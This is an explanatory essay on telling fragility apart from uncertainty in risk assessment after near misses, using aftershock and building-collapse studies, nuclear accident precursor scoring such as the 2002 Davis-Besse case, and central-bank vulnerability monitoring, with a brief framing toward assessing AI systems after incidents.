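# Separating fragility from uncertainty when assessing AI risk after near misses and partial failures

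## What an incident can change: hazard, fragility and uncertainty

A system's fragility is the chance that it fails when hit by a disturbance of a given strength. Uncertainty is how poorly anyone knows a quantity, including that chance. An incident that stops short of disaster can change either one without changing the other, but a single estimate of risk combines the two. Earthquake engineers and bank supervisors have worked on this problem for decades. Companies and governments now face it too when they must decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is still fit to use after an incident that could have been much worse.

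After a large earthquake, two neighbouring office buildings of the same design might both be still standing, one with cracks in its concrete columns and the other with none. The US Geological Survey (USGS) issues its first aftershock forecast 20 minutes after the main shock, with figures for the next day, week, month and year. The forecast is the same for both buildings. Hardebeck and Poulos (2026), in *Estimating Aftershock Risk for Entry into Earthquake-Damaged Buildings*, also calculate the chance of strong shaking at a damaged building while people are inside. Their simplest version needs only the magnitude of the main shock and the length of the visit, and does not take the state of the columns into account. But if the cracks are a sign of serious damage, an aftershock that the uncracked building would survive could bring the cracked one down.

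*Elevated Collapse Risk Based on Decaying Aftershock Hazard and Damaged Building Fragilities* (Hulsey, Galvis and colleagues, 2024) models the effects of aftershocks and building damage separately for San Francisco. Ten days after a magnitude 7 earthquake on the San Andreas fault, aftershocks alone raise the collapse risk of an undamaged building that takes one second to sway back and forth to about 2.5 times its everyday level. Damage alone roughly doubles the risk for a building that has lost a fifth of its capacity to withstand shaking. This increase remains after the aftershocks have died away and lasts until someone repairs the building.

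### Hazard, exposure and fragility

Specialists in natural disasters usually break risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the scheme with earthquakes before they apply it to AI. The hazard is the earthquake itself, with its probability and magnitude. Exposure covers the people and property in the zone that it could strike. Vulnerability is how susceptible those people and that property are to harm, which depends on building standards but also on response plans and temporary shelters. Fragility is narrower than vulnerability in this sense, since it concerns only whether the system fails and leaves out how well people cope afterwards. (Central banks use "vulnerability" for the underlying weakness of a financial system, which is closer to fragility.)

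An incident can also change exposure quickly. Two large earthquakes struck Kumamoto in Japan in April 2016, and many residents had left their homes by the time of the second, which reduced their exposure but did not make the houses any stronger. Nakashima, Okada and Shinoda (2017), in *The Importance of Seismic Death Risk Assessment of Households*, estimate that the evacuation reduced the death toll by 128.

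*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the breakdown to AI as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only means that the three interact. In its driving example, slowing down reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The paper sorts AI safety research the same way. Robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment, which tries to rid AI systems of dangerous goals and tendencies, lowers the hazard.

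In that scheme the AI system is often the source of danger and people are the vulnerable party. But when we ask whether an incident has weakened the AI system, the system corresponds to the building, together with its safeguards and the staff who run it. The hazard is then any disturbance that might set off a failure, such as an attacker's instructions, an input unlike anything in training, or a sudden surge in use. How far this analogy with buildings holds is an empirical question.

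Fragility also depends on what counts as failure. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025) defines fragility as "the ease with which an object fails" and requires anyone measuring it to define failure first. Failure might mean collapse for a building or insolvency for a bank. An AI system could fail easily by taking unauthorised actions but not by leaking confidential data, so calling it "fragile" tells us very little unless we specify the type of failure.

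### Shocks times chances

The simplest way to join hazard and fragility is a multiplication:

rate of disasters = rate of shocks × chance that a shock causes failure

Suppose a system meets one serious shock a year, and each shock has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking it. Disaster comes once a century on average. Then an incident damages the system, and the chance that each shock breaks it rises to 1 in 10. Shocks still arrive once a year, so anyone who only counted shocks would see no change. But disaster now comes once a decade on average, and the chance of at least one within ten years rises from about 10 per cent to about 65 per cent.

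Someone who had only the final figure, one disaster a decade, could not tell this case from one in which the system had stayed sound and shocks had become ten times as frequent. Margalef and colleagues give an invented example in which the two factors pull in opposite directions. In their Japan an earthquake has a probability of 0.2 and brings down a given building with probability 0.3, so the overall chance of collapse is 0.06. In their Spain the building is twice as likely to collapse in an earthquake, at 0.6, but earthquakes have a probability of only 0.05, and the overall chance is 0.03. The Spanish building is the more fragile and the less likely to fall. (They accept the overall chance as a measure of fragility too. It is easier to estimate, but it lets the frequency of earthquakes back in.)

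Real shocks vary in strength. Hulsey and colleagues therefore multiply how often each strength of shaking occurs by the chance of collapse at that strength, then add up the results. Engineers plot the chance of collapse at each strength as a fragility curve.

The multiplication assumes that failure needs a shock, but a badly damaged system may fail without one. Gallagher, Reasenberg and Poland (1999), in *Earthquake Aftershocks*, describe a residential building that began to lean in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, leaned further under its own weight, and collapsed within 48 hours. The worked example also holds the rate of shocks fixed while fragility rises. That is reasonable for earthquakes, because damage to a building doesn't make another earthquake more likely. But attackers look for weakened computer systems, so with AI a rise in fragility could also increase the rate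 of shocks.

### What people do not know

Uncertainty has two sources, randomness and lack of knowledge, and further study reduces only the second. A fair die has a known 1 in 6 chance of landing on six, but no amount of studying the die will help predict a roll. An engineer looking at a cracked column may not know whether the building's chance of collapse in a strong aftershock is 1 in 100 or 1 in 5, and can improve that estimate by studying the building further.

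The fragility figure already includes much of the randomness. Two aftershocks of the same strength shake a building differently, and a failure chance of 1 in 10 allows for that. The remaining uncertainty is about whether 1 in 10 is the right number. But what counts as randomness can depend on what can be measured. Margalef and colleagues mention ceramic specimens that look identical but break under different loads because of air bubbles inside. The differences look like chance to a tester who cannot see the bubbles, but a scanner that found them would make much of the variation predictable.

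An incident can make a risk more uncertain without changing the best estimate of it. Suppose engineers put a building's chance of failing in an earthquake at 1 in 100 and were confident that it lay between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. After an earthquake, the building has cracks that nobody can explain. The engineers' best estimate is still 1 in 100, but now they can only place the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Sometimes assessors cannot give even a range. Zanotti and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI systems have so many possible uses that assessors often cannot attach meaningful probabilities to what might go wrong, a condition they call severe uncertainty.

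The timing of shocks, the fragility of the system and the final outcome can differ in how predictable they are. Aftershocks follow a regular pattern on average, with about half as many on the second day as on the first, and about a tenth as many on the tenth. Gallagher and colleagues put the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more at 46 per cent for the week that begins ten days after a magnitude 7 earthquake, but they say that nobody can predict the time, place or size of any single aftershock. An engineer may likewise be quite sure that a building is weak without being able to predict when it will fall.

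### Four incidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In a partial failure, some components or defences fail but the whole system does not. Two aircraft passing too close to each other is a near miss with nothing broken. The cracked building is a partial failure, and also a near miss if people were inside. We can't tell from either label how fragility or uncertainty has changed, as four everyday incidents show.

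| What the incident changes | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility only | A driver has a puncture and fits the only spare. The next puncture will end the journey, and the driver knows it. | Replace the spare; until then, keep to short trips |
| Uncertainty only | A ladder falls off a van. It is in fact as strong as before, but its owner cannot rule out a hidden crack. | Inspect the ladder |
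| Both | A climbing rope holds a hard fall over a sharp edge. It has lost strength, and the climber cannot tell how much. | Stop using the rope; inspect or replace it |
| Neither | Too many heaters trip a circuit breaker, which cuts the power as its owner expected. | Unplug a heater and reset the breaker |

Cracked columns could indicate a change in fragility or only in uncertainty. Raghunandan, Liel and Luco (2015), in *Aftershock collapse vulnerability assessment of reinforced concrete frame structures*, simulated four modern buildings in California and found that damage short of severe did not affect their resistance to collapse. Where an earthquake had pushed one floor sideways relative to the next by 4 per cent or more of the storey height, the building lost about 40 per cent of its median capacity to resist aftershocks. A tenant who sees cracks after milder damage has good reason to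 be less sure of the building, even though it resists collapse as well as before.

An incident can also reduce uncertainty. Engineers test bridges by parking heavy trucks at critical points and checking whether the damage stays within acceptable limits. An unplanned overload that leaves a bridge unharmed can provide some of the same information.

### Repair or inspection

Separating fragility from uncertainty is useful in practice because a damaged system needs repair, or lighter use in the meantime, while a poorly understood one needs inspection. The tagging system that California developed for buildings after earthquakes provides for all three responses. Gallagher and colleagues show a house with a leaning, broken chimney and a yellow placard, which means restricted use. The residents may live there, but they may not light the fire, enter the room with the chimney or stand beneath it outside.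 A red placard keeps people out of a building until someone has evaluated it in more detail, repaired it, or both.

The same guidance adjusts exposure for emergency visits to red-tagged buildings that are stable. After an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more, it recommends waiting one day before a two-hour visit, three days before an eight-hour visit and eight days before a 24-hour stay. Unstable buildings are off limits without written permission, and the rules initially count a building as unstable if it is so badly damaged that nobody can readily determine its stability. This caution is sensible when lives are at stake, but an inspection may clear a building that turns out to be sound, while it does nothing to strengthen a weak one.

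The Canterbury Television building in Christchurch, New Zealand, received a green sticker, which allows normal use, after a rapid assessment following the September 2010 earthquake (Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch*, 2018). It collapsed in the February 2011 earthquake, killing 115 people. According to evidence given to the official inquiry and reported by the broadcaster RNZ, an engineer had recommended a further look at a major structural wall after the first earthquake, but nobody followed this up.

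The building's collapse in the second earthquake does not by itself show that the first had weakened it. Fenwick and Bradley, in *Collapse of the Canterbury Television (CTV) Building*, point to weaknesses from sub-standard detailing in a structure designed in the mid-1980s, so the building had serious faults before either earthquake. A thorough inspection might have found old faults or new damage. But an assessor who wants to know whether incidents make systems weaker has to tell the two apart, and a record of successive failures is not enough to do that.

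### Four positions on AI

Four schools of thought bear on whether AI risk assessors should distinguish hazard, fragility and uncertainty. Reliability engineers hold that damage changes a system's measurable chance of failure, so assessors should measure it again after an incident. Financial supervisors track weakness because they cannot forecast when the next shock will come but can see how much loss banks could absorb. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that an incident is one more piece of evidence and that a single, properly revised probability is enough. Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complex systems running, doubt that fragility is a property of the system at all, since so much depends on how its operators respond at the time.

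They disagree on three questions about AI. The first is whether a partial failure leaves an AI system damaged, as an earthquake can leave a column, or whether restoring a saved copy returns the system to its earlier state. The second is whether incident records can show a change in fragility, since the number of incidents recorded also depends on how many people use AI and how many report problems. The third is whether tracking fragility separately would lead to better decisions.

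## The reliability engineers' case: damage shifts a measurable curve

Nuclear engineers have separated fragility from uncertainty for more than forty years. *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant* (Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues, 1980) describes a method for estimating how likely an earthquake was to melt the core of Oyster Creek, a reactor in New Jersey. Kennedy and colleagues combined the earthquake hazard with the fragility of each structure, pipe and control in a model of the whole plant. Their main addition to earlier work was to attach an uncertainty to both the hazard and the fragility estimates.

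### Capacity and its two spreads

A component's capacity is the strongest shaking that it can take. Engineers often state it as a peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. In the model, capacity A is a product of three terms:

A = Am × εR × εU

Am is the best estimate of the median capacity, the acceleration at which the component is as likely to fail as to survive. The other two terms, εR and εU, are random multipliers with a median of 1. εR represents randomness, and εU represents lack of knowledge. Both are lognormal, so their logarithms follow bell curves, with standard deviations βR and βU. If βR is 0.25, randomness alone changes the capacity by a factor of less than 1.3, up or down, in about two out of three cases.

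Kennedy and colleagues use βR for differences between earthquakes of the same peak acceleration and natural variation in the strength of materials. βU covers gaps in the engineers' knowledge of the materials and errors from simplified calculations. They preferred this to "a single probability of failure estimate with no estimate of the uncertainty".

Lack of knowledge turns the single fragility curve into a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Ni, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Seismic Fragility Analysis for Structures, Systems, and Components of Nuclear Power Plants*, give the formula. At acceleration a and confidence level Q, the chance of failure is

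F = Φ( [ln(a/Am) + βU × Φ⁻¹(Q)] / βR )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. On the 95 per cent curve, engineers are 95 per cent sure that the true chance of failure is no higher than the one shown. The three parameters do different jobs. Am fixes where the family sits along the scale of shaking, βR fixes how gradually each curve climbs, and βU fixes how far apart the curves stand. So damage that lowers Am moves every curve towards weaker shaking, while an inspection that lowers βU draws the curves together.

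Engineers often boil the family down to one number with an ungainly name, the "high confidence of low probability of failure" value, or HCLPF. It is the acceleration at which they are 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance corresponds to 1.65 standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve, and 95 per cent confidence adds another 1.65, this time for βU. Putting both into the formula and solving for a gives

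HCLPF = Am × exp(−1.65 × (βR + βU))

### A worked example

Suppose an earthquake of 0.3g shakes a component with a median capacity of 0.9g, a βR of 0.25 and a βU of 0.35. To get a single chance of failure, we average over what the engineers do not know. The averaged curve has the same median and a combined spread of √(βR² + βU²), which is 0.43 here. A shock of 0.3g lies about 2.6 of these spreads below the median, so the averaged chance of failure is about 0.5 per cent.

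The table compares this starting point with three possible results of an incident, and with a different component that is weaker but better understood. βR is 0.25 throughout.

| Case | Am | βU | Averaged failure chance at 0.3g | Middle (50%) curve | 95% curve | HCLPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9g | 0.35 | 0.5% | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 0.33g |
| Damage halves capacity | 0.45g | 0.35 | 17% | 5% | 75% | 0.17g |
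| Inspection narrows uncertainty | 0.9g | 0.10 | 0.002% | 0.0006% | 0.009% | 0.51g |
| Unexplained cracks widen uncertainty | 0.9g | 0.60 | 4.5% | 0.0006% | 33% | 0.22g |
| Weaker component, well understood | 0.6g | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.34g |

Damage that halves the capacity raises the averaged chance of failure more than thirtyfold. A 40 per cent loss, which Raghunandan and colleagues found in severely damaged concrete frames, would take the chance to about 9 per cent. An inspection that cuts βU to 0.10 lowers the averaged chance more than 200-fold, but it doesn't change the component, so the middle curve stays where it was.

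The averaged figure is so sensitive to βU because, at 0.3g, almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the median capacity. If the engineers' best estimate of the median is right, the component fails about 6 times in a million. The average is nearly a thousand times higher because it includes the small chance that they have badly overestimated the capacity.

Suppose that after an earthquake a regulator learns only that the averaged chance has risen from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. Unexplained cracks could have caused this by raising βU to 0.60 without any loss of strength, in which case the component needs an inspection. Damage that removed nearly a third of the component's capacity would have caused the same rise with βU unchanged, but the component would then need a repair.

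The HCLPF uses both spreads, but it does not distinguish such cases because it adds the spreads together. The weaker but well-understood component in the last row has almost the same HCLPF and the same averaged chance of failure as the starting component, though its median capacity is one-third lower. Engineers who want to know what an incident has changed therefore have to report the median and both spreads.

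### A curve for each state of damage

The model so far describes a component in one condition. After an earthquake, engineers need to know which curve applies now, and the usual method for buildings does not determine that. Jodha and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control*, point out that the method often assumes the structure is still as it was when new. Repeating the calculation twenty years later then gives the same fragility, whatever corrosion and earlier earthquakes have done, which is correct only if all the damage has been perfectly repaired.

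State-dependent fragility deals with this by giving each level of existing damage its own curve. In *UQ state-dependent framework for seismic fragility assessment of industrial components*, Nardin, Marelli and colleagues (2024) define such a curve as the chance of reaching a given level of damage, given the strength of shaking and the structure's condition beforehand. They estimate the curves by simulating sequences of earthquakes and sorting the results by the structure's condition before each one. This takes so many simulations that they train a fast statistical model to stand in for the full one. They applied the method to a vertical tank on a steel frame that had been tested on a shaking table.

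For any one strength of shaking, the results form a transition matrix. Each row is a starting state and each column is a state after the shock. These figures are invented:

| State before the shock | Undamaged after | Damaged after | Collapsed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Damaged | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Collapsed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A new building has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in the first shock. If the same shaking returns before any repair, there is a further 1.8 per cent chance that the building survives the first shock unharmed and collapses in the second, and a 1.6 per cent chance that it is damaged in the first and collapses in the second. The total chance of collapse is 5.4 per cent. An assessor who treated the building as new each time would get about 4 per cent.

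The matrix also shows the value of inspecting a building between the shocks. An undamaged building has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in the second shock, and a damaged one has a 20 per cent chance. An inspector who can see whether the building is damaged knows which figure to use. Someone who knows only that it is still standing should put the chance at about 3.5 per cent, although no building in this example has that chance of collapse.

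Nardin, Marelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, add repair, as a rate at which workers return a slightly damaged building to its original state. They weight the chance of each transition between damage states by how often each strength of shaking occurs, which gives yearly rates. Their main case is a three-storey steel frame with diagonal braces, hypothetically located in L'Aquila in central Italy. The building can be undamaged, slightly damaged or severely damaged, and the model allows no recovery from severe damage.

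If repairs take a median of 30 days, the frame has an 81 per cent chance of being undamaged after 50 years, a 1 per cent chance of being slightly damaged and an 18 per cent chance of having suffered severe damage. If repairs take a median of a year, the figures are 73, 8 and 19 per cent. After a century, the chance of severe damage is 33 per cent with fast repair and 35 per cent with slow repair. Nardin and colleagues caution that the frame's builders designed it for shaking-table experiments and did not try to make it especially reliable. They also modelled a version that rests on sliding bearings, which has a 1 to 2 per cent chance of severe damage in 50 years. However, they used their judgement to shift the braced frame's fragility curves for this version, so the comparison illustrates the method rather than measuring how the two frames differ.

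In these results, taking a year over repairs instead of a month raises the 50-year chance of severe damage by only one percentage point. Slow repair mostly means that the building spends more of its life damaged, about 7 per cent of the time instead of 0.6 per cent. But the calculation leaves out aftershocks and assumes that earthquakes arrive independently, so a second strong one seldom comes during repairs. Aftershocks are most frequent in the first days, before anyone has had time to repair anything. Hulsey and colleagues' San Francisco results, in which damage alone doubled a building's risk of collapse, concern that period. Residual damage therefore adds most to the total risk where shocks come in clusters or repairs take a very long time.

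### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

A fragility curve covers a component or a building. To assess a near miss for a whole nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close the plant came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. In 1978 an expert committee urged the agency to analyse operating experience more systematically, and an inquiry into the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island made the same recommendation. Through the resulting programme, the NRC identifies precursors, events that would have led to core damage if further failures had occurred. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of score.

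After an upset at a nuclear plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability. They treat the upset and any equipment failures that came with it as certain, because they happened, and use a computer model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. This probability measures fragility in the strict sense. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. An operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply as well, and then a pressure relief valve did not close properly. Operators brought the plant back under control, and the event's conditional core damage probability was 1 in 100.

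When equipment was broken or weakened but no upset occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. This increase depends on how often upsets happen and how long the fault lasts, as well as on how fragile the plant was. Suppose a fault raises the chance of core damage in an upset from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and upsets happen once in ten years. If the fault lasts a year, the increase is about 1 in 1,000. If it lasts a day, the increase is less than 3 in a million, although the plant was just as fragile during the fault. When an injection system at the Hatch plant in Georgia was out of action for about four hours in December 2023, analysts did not run the calculation because the outage was so short.

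An event counts as a precursor at a score of 10⁻⁶ and as a significant precursor at 10⁻³. The precursor threshold for upsets is higher at plants where losing feedwater or the condenser beyond recovery would by itself score more than 10⁻⁶. At those plants, the larger of the two scores is the threshold. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 was not a precursor because it scored 6×10⁻⁶, below the plant's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵.

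Analysts also look for "windowed" events, in which two faults overlap in time. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. For five days of that month the plant's other generator was out for maintenance. Each absence might be tolerable alone, but during those five days a loss of grid power would have left the plant without either generator. The NRC's inspection process generally scores each deficiency separately and would miss the overlap. The precursor programme scores the faults together, though analysts search back through no more than a year of reports, and operators do not usually have to report the failure of one train of equipment where others can do the same job. (Resilience engineers go further and hold that complex systems always run with some faults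 present.)

Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year, one of which was identified without such a report. Most precursors contribute very little to the total risk. Two of the 74 recorded in the ten years to 2024, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of it. A simple count of near misses would give each of those two the same weight as any other.

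### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent event on the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors also occurred at Davis-Besse, but this time nothing had upset the plant. After it shut down for refuelling in February 2002, inspectors found cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. On 6 March, during repairs, one of the nozzles tipped against the one next to it. The next day, workers finished clearing boric acid deposits from around it and found a hole in the steel. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity was about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained there to hold in the reactor's pressure.

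The operator concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Over that time the vessel grew weaker, but the estimated chance of its bursting did not change. In March 2002 the estimate changed within days, although the vessel was no weaker than it had been a month earlier. The vessel had begun to weaken years before the estimate changed, so an assessor who dated the damage from its discovery would have been badly wrong.

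The plant had two more faults. If the lid had burst, pumps would have had to collect the escaping water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back through the core. Unsuitable paint and other debris could have clogged the sump's screen. The high-pressure pumps had a design flaw that would have let debris in the water wreck them. All three faults had existed together for at least a year, so the NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) scores them together for the year before the discovery. The main changes to the plant model were these:

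| Input to the model | Usual value | Value for Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss of coolant, per year | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| Medium loss of coolant, per year | 0.00004 | 0.015 |
| Small loss of coolant, per year | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| Sump clogs after a large loss of coolant | 0.00005 | 0.2 |

The increase in core damage probability was 6×10⁻³, or 6 in 1,000. Most of it came from a single chain of events. The NRC put the chance of a large loss of coolant at 0.03, the chance that the sump would then clog at 0.2, and the chance that a clogged sump would make the pumps fail at 0.8. Multiplying these gives nearly 5 in 1,000.

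The faults were more dangerous together than any one of them was alone. The corroded lid made a large loss of coolant 6,000 times more likely, and the debris disabled a defence the plant would have needed after such a loss. When the analysts assessed the faults separately, the sump scored between a few in a million and a few in 100,000, the high-pressure pumps scored a few in a million, and the lid scored above 1 in 10,000.

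Hazard and fragility are also harder to separate in this case. An earthquake comes from outside a building, but here the disturbance, a burst lid, would have come from the damage itself. The corrosion made the reactor as a whole more fragile, but if we treat only the emergency cooling equipment as the system, the corrosion raised the hazard and the debris raised the fragility. Either description works if the analyst uses it throughout, because counting the corroded lid as both hazard and fragility would exaggerate the risk.

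To get the figure of 0.03, the NRC's analysts treated the past condition of the lid as unknown. They asked experts to judge how large the cavity had been a year earlier and when the flaw had started, simulated many possible histories of cracking and corrosion, and counted how often the lid burst. The result averages over ignorance in the way Kennedy and colleagues had warned against. The NRC could not calculate an uncertainty range for the final score, so it reran the model with different assumptions. With the corroded lid in place, changing the assumptions about the sump moved the score from a few in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. The analysts thought new information was unlikely to change their conclusions much. That is fair if their only conclusion is that the event far exceeded the one-in-a-thousand threshold, but the score of 6×10⁻³ is not a precise measurement.

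The score also doesn't apply to the plant after repair, because it covers only the year up to February 2002. To decide whether the plant was fit to restart, engineers would have needed a new calculation with a sound lid, a clean sump and redesigned pumps, and a search for anything they had failed to fix. Precursor scores measure how bad a near miss was. Judging whether it left residual damage takes an up-to-date fragility estimate, since a plant with an alarming precursor on its record can now be in excellent order, while another with a trivial score can still have a weakened part.

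### Missing sequences and expert judgement

The main technical objection is that the scores cover only accidents that someone has thought to model. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can prove a list of accident sequences complete. Even the model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, with more than 200 initiating events, 21,000 basic events and 10,000 pages of documentation, could leave something out. The paper cites a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 per cent of the notable precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

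Some gaps in the NRC's plant models are well known. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all the models only in December 2017, and analysts began to count high winds in 2020. In 2024 most of the models still lacked internal fires or floods, which analysts had to judge separately. A wide uncertainty range does not account for such gaps, because βU describes only doubt about what the model includes. If the model omits an accident sequence, the risk estimate is too low and its range may be too narrow. Scoring AI incidents this way would first require a comparable model of how the AI system can fail.

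Fragility curves also depend partly on judgement. In *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report for the NRC, Ellingwood (1994) notes that expert panels can reach quite different core damage probabilities from the same data, and remarks that engineers can make a plant safe more easily than they can work out how risky it is. Estimates for a single plant often span several orders of magnitude. At the Zion plant in Illinois, the 90th percentile estimate for a release of radioactive material was 1,000 times the 10th percentile estimate.

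A component's calculated capacity depends partly on how engineers describe the earthquake. Ni and colleagues calculated the HCLPF of one heat exchanger using two standard descriptions with different mixtures of fast and slow shaking, and got 0.26g with one and 0.34g with the other. Those figures are peak ground accelerations, which are a poor guide to how hard an earthquake shakes the exchanger at its main frequency of about eight cycles a second. Measuring the shaking at that frequency instead only narrowed the gap from 24 to 22 per cent, and the description that had given the lower capacity now gave the higher one. Engineers can compare fragility before and after an incident only if they describe the disturbance in the same way both times.

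The engineers reply that many of these doubts affect the final result less than one would expect. Ellingwood reworked the earthquake risk studies of three American plants and varied the assumptions about fragility: the size of βR, the shape of the curves, whether components tend to fail together, and how often diesel generators fail for other reasons. The average probabilities of the accident sequences changed by a factor of two or less. Plausible mistakes in design and construction also had little effect, at least where analysts could represent them as a change in a component's fragility. Most of the very wide spread in the results came from uncertainty about how often strong earthquakes occur.

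Suppose that shaking becomes four times rarer each time its strength doubles. Halving the capacity of the component in the worked example is then equivalent to doubling the strength of every earthquake, so the component fails four times as often. Cutting βU from 0.35 to 0.10 lowers the yearly rate of failure by only about 20 per cent, even though it cut the chance of failure at 0.3g more than 200-fold. Most failures come from earthquakes much stronger than 0.3g, which threaten the component whether or not the engineers know its capacity precisely. Damage can therefore affect the yearly failure rate much more than ignorance does, even though ignorance dominates the estimate of whether the component would survive one moderate shock.

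This reply does not answer the charge of incompleteness, because Ellingwood varied the numbers inside existing models and could not test sequences that the models lacked. Engineers answer that charge by arguing that the models are better at comparing risks than at estimating their absolute levels. An omission that affects a plant equally before and after a fault largely cancels out of the comparison, unless the fault lies in the part that the model leaves out. Engineers also argue that precursors reveal missing sequences, which the NRC then uses to correct its models. That works only if the unexpected sequence first appears as a near miss rather than a disaster.

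Wheatley and colleagues compared the models with the accident record. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.15 accidents in the 15,000 reactor-years that the world's plants had accumulated. There had been five, counting three reactors at Fukushima, but the record includes early years when plants were much less safe. By adding up the scores of American precursors, they estimated that the core damage frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, to a level close to what the plant models give. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the precursor scores come from the same kind of model. Bayesian analysts also use precursors as evidence about accident rates.

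Engineers can also make decisions about a particular plant without forecasting earthquakes. In a seismic margin study, they choose an earthquake stronger than the one the plant was designed for and check whether the HCLPF of the whole plant exceeds it. They still need the fragility curves and a model of how the plant's systems depend on one another, but not an estimate of how often such an earthquake will strike, which is the least certain part of the full calculation. Ellingwood notes that when the analysis leaves out the uncertainty about earthquakes, assumptions about fragility that hardly affected the full risk estimate become relatively more important.

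## The financial case: fragility can be tracked when shocks cannot be forecast

Central banks can measure how much loss banks and borrowers could absorb, even though they do not expect to know what will start the next crisis, which might be a war, a property slump or the collapse of a single firm. Engineers carry out a seismic margin study in much the same way, without forecasting the earthquake.

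The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that shocks are inherently hard to predict, but the Fed can monitor vulnerabilities, the features of the financial system that would make stress worse, as they build up and recede over time. *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Covitz, Liang and Adrian, 2015) sets out the framework behind this approach, in which shocks are difficult to prevent and vulnerabilities amplify them, so preventive policy should aim at the vulnerabilities.

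Stress tests link a vulnerability such as thin capital to the fragility it causes. Supervisors assume a severe recession and estimate how much capital each bank would have left at the end, which gives roughly one point on an engineer's fragility curve.

### What central banks watch

Other institutions use the same division with different lists. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2024) explain in *Communication for financial crisis prevention* that the European Central Bank separates vulnerabilities from the triggers that could expose them, then combines the two into scenarios of how a crisis might unfold. A trigger that has limited effects in a resilient system can cause a crisis in a weak one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tracks weaknesses across many countries, using a framework that Adrian, He and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Monitoring Framework for Global Financial Stability*.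 The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) has a practical reason for concentrating on vulnerabilities. It points out in *A Conceptual Framework for Assessing Financial Stability* (2025) that a small open economy cannot stop a shock that starts overseas.

| Framework | Vulnerabilities tracked |
|---|---|
| Covitz and colleagues | Leverage, maturity transformation, interconnectedness, complexity and the pricing of risk, across banks, shadow banks, asset markets and the non-financial economy |
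| Federal Reserve | High asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, funding risks |
| IMF, in Adrian and colleagues | High asset prices, leverage and funding mismatches at financial firms, borrowers' debts |
| RBA | Credit exposure, asset price exposure, operational exposure, complexity, leverage, liquidity and funding, other vulnerabilities |

Leverage is borrowing relative to a firm's own capital. Maturity transformation means funding long-term loans with money that investors can withdraw at short notice, as banks do with deposits. Shadow banks are lenders outside the regular banking system.

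In May 2026 the Federal Reserve rated pressure from high asset prices as elevated, leverage in the financial sector as notable, and both funding risks and business and household borrowing as moderate. Hedge funds' leverage was close to its record. By November it was at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve's next report.

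The shocks that people feared changed much faster. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026) surveyed 20 market contacts about which shocks would do the most harm over the next 12 to 18 months. None of the contacts surveyed in autumn 2025 mentioned an oil shock, but 70 per cent did in spring 2026, during a conflict in Iran. By November AI had become the most cited risk. Such surveys record fears and do not forecast events, but a supervisor who had prepared only for the shocks on the autumn list would have missed one that most contacts named six months later.

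Shocks and vulnerabilities sometimes overlap. High asset prices can fall a long way, so they increase both the chance of a damaging shock and the harm it would do. An overpriced market is like the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, where the disturbance would have come from the weakness itself. An analyst estimating hazard and fragility separately has to decide whether to count an overpriced market as hazard or as fragility.

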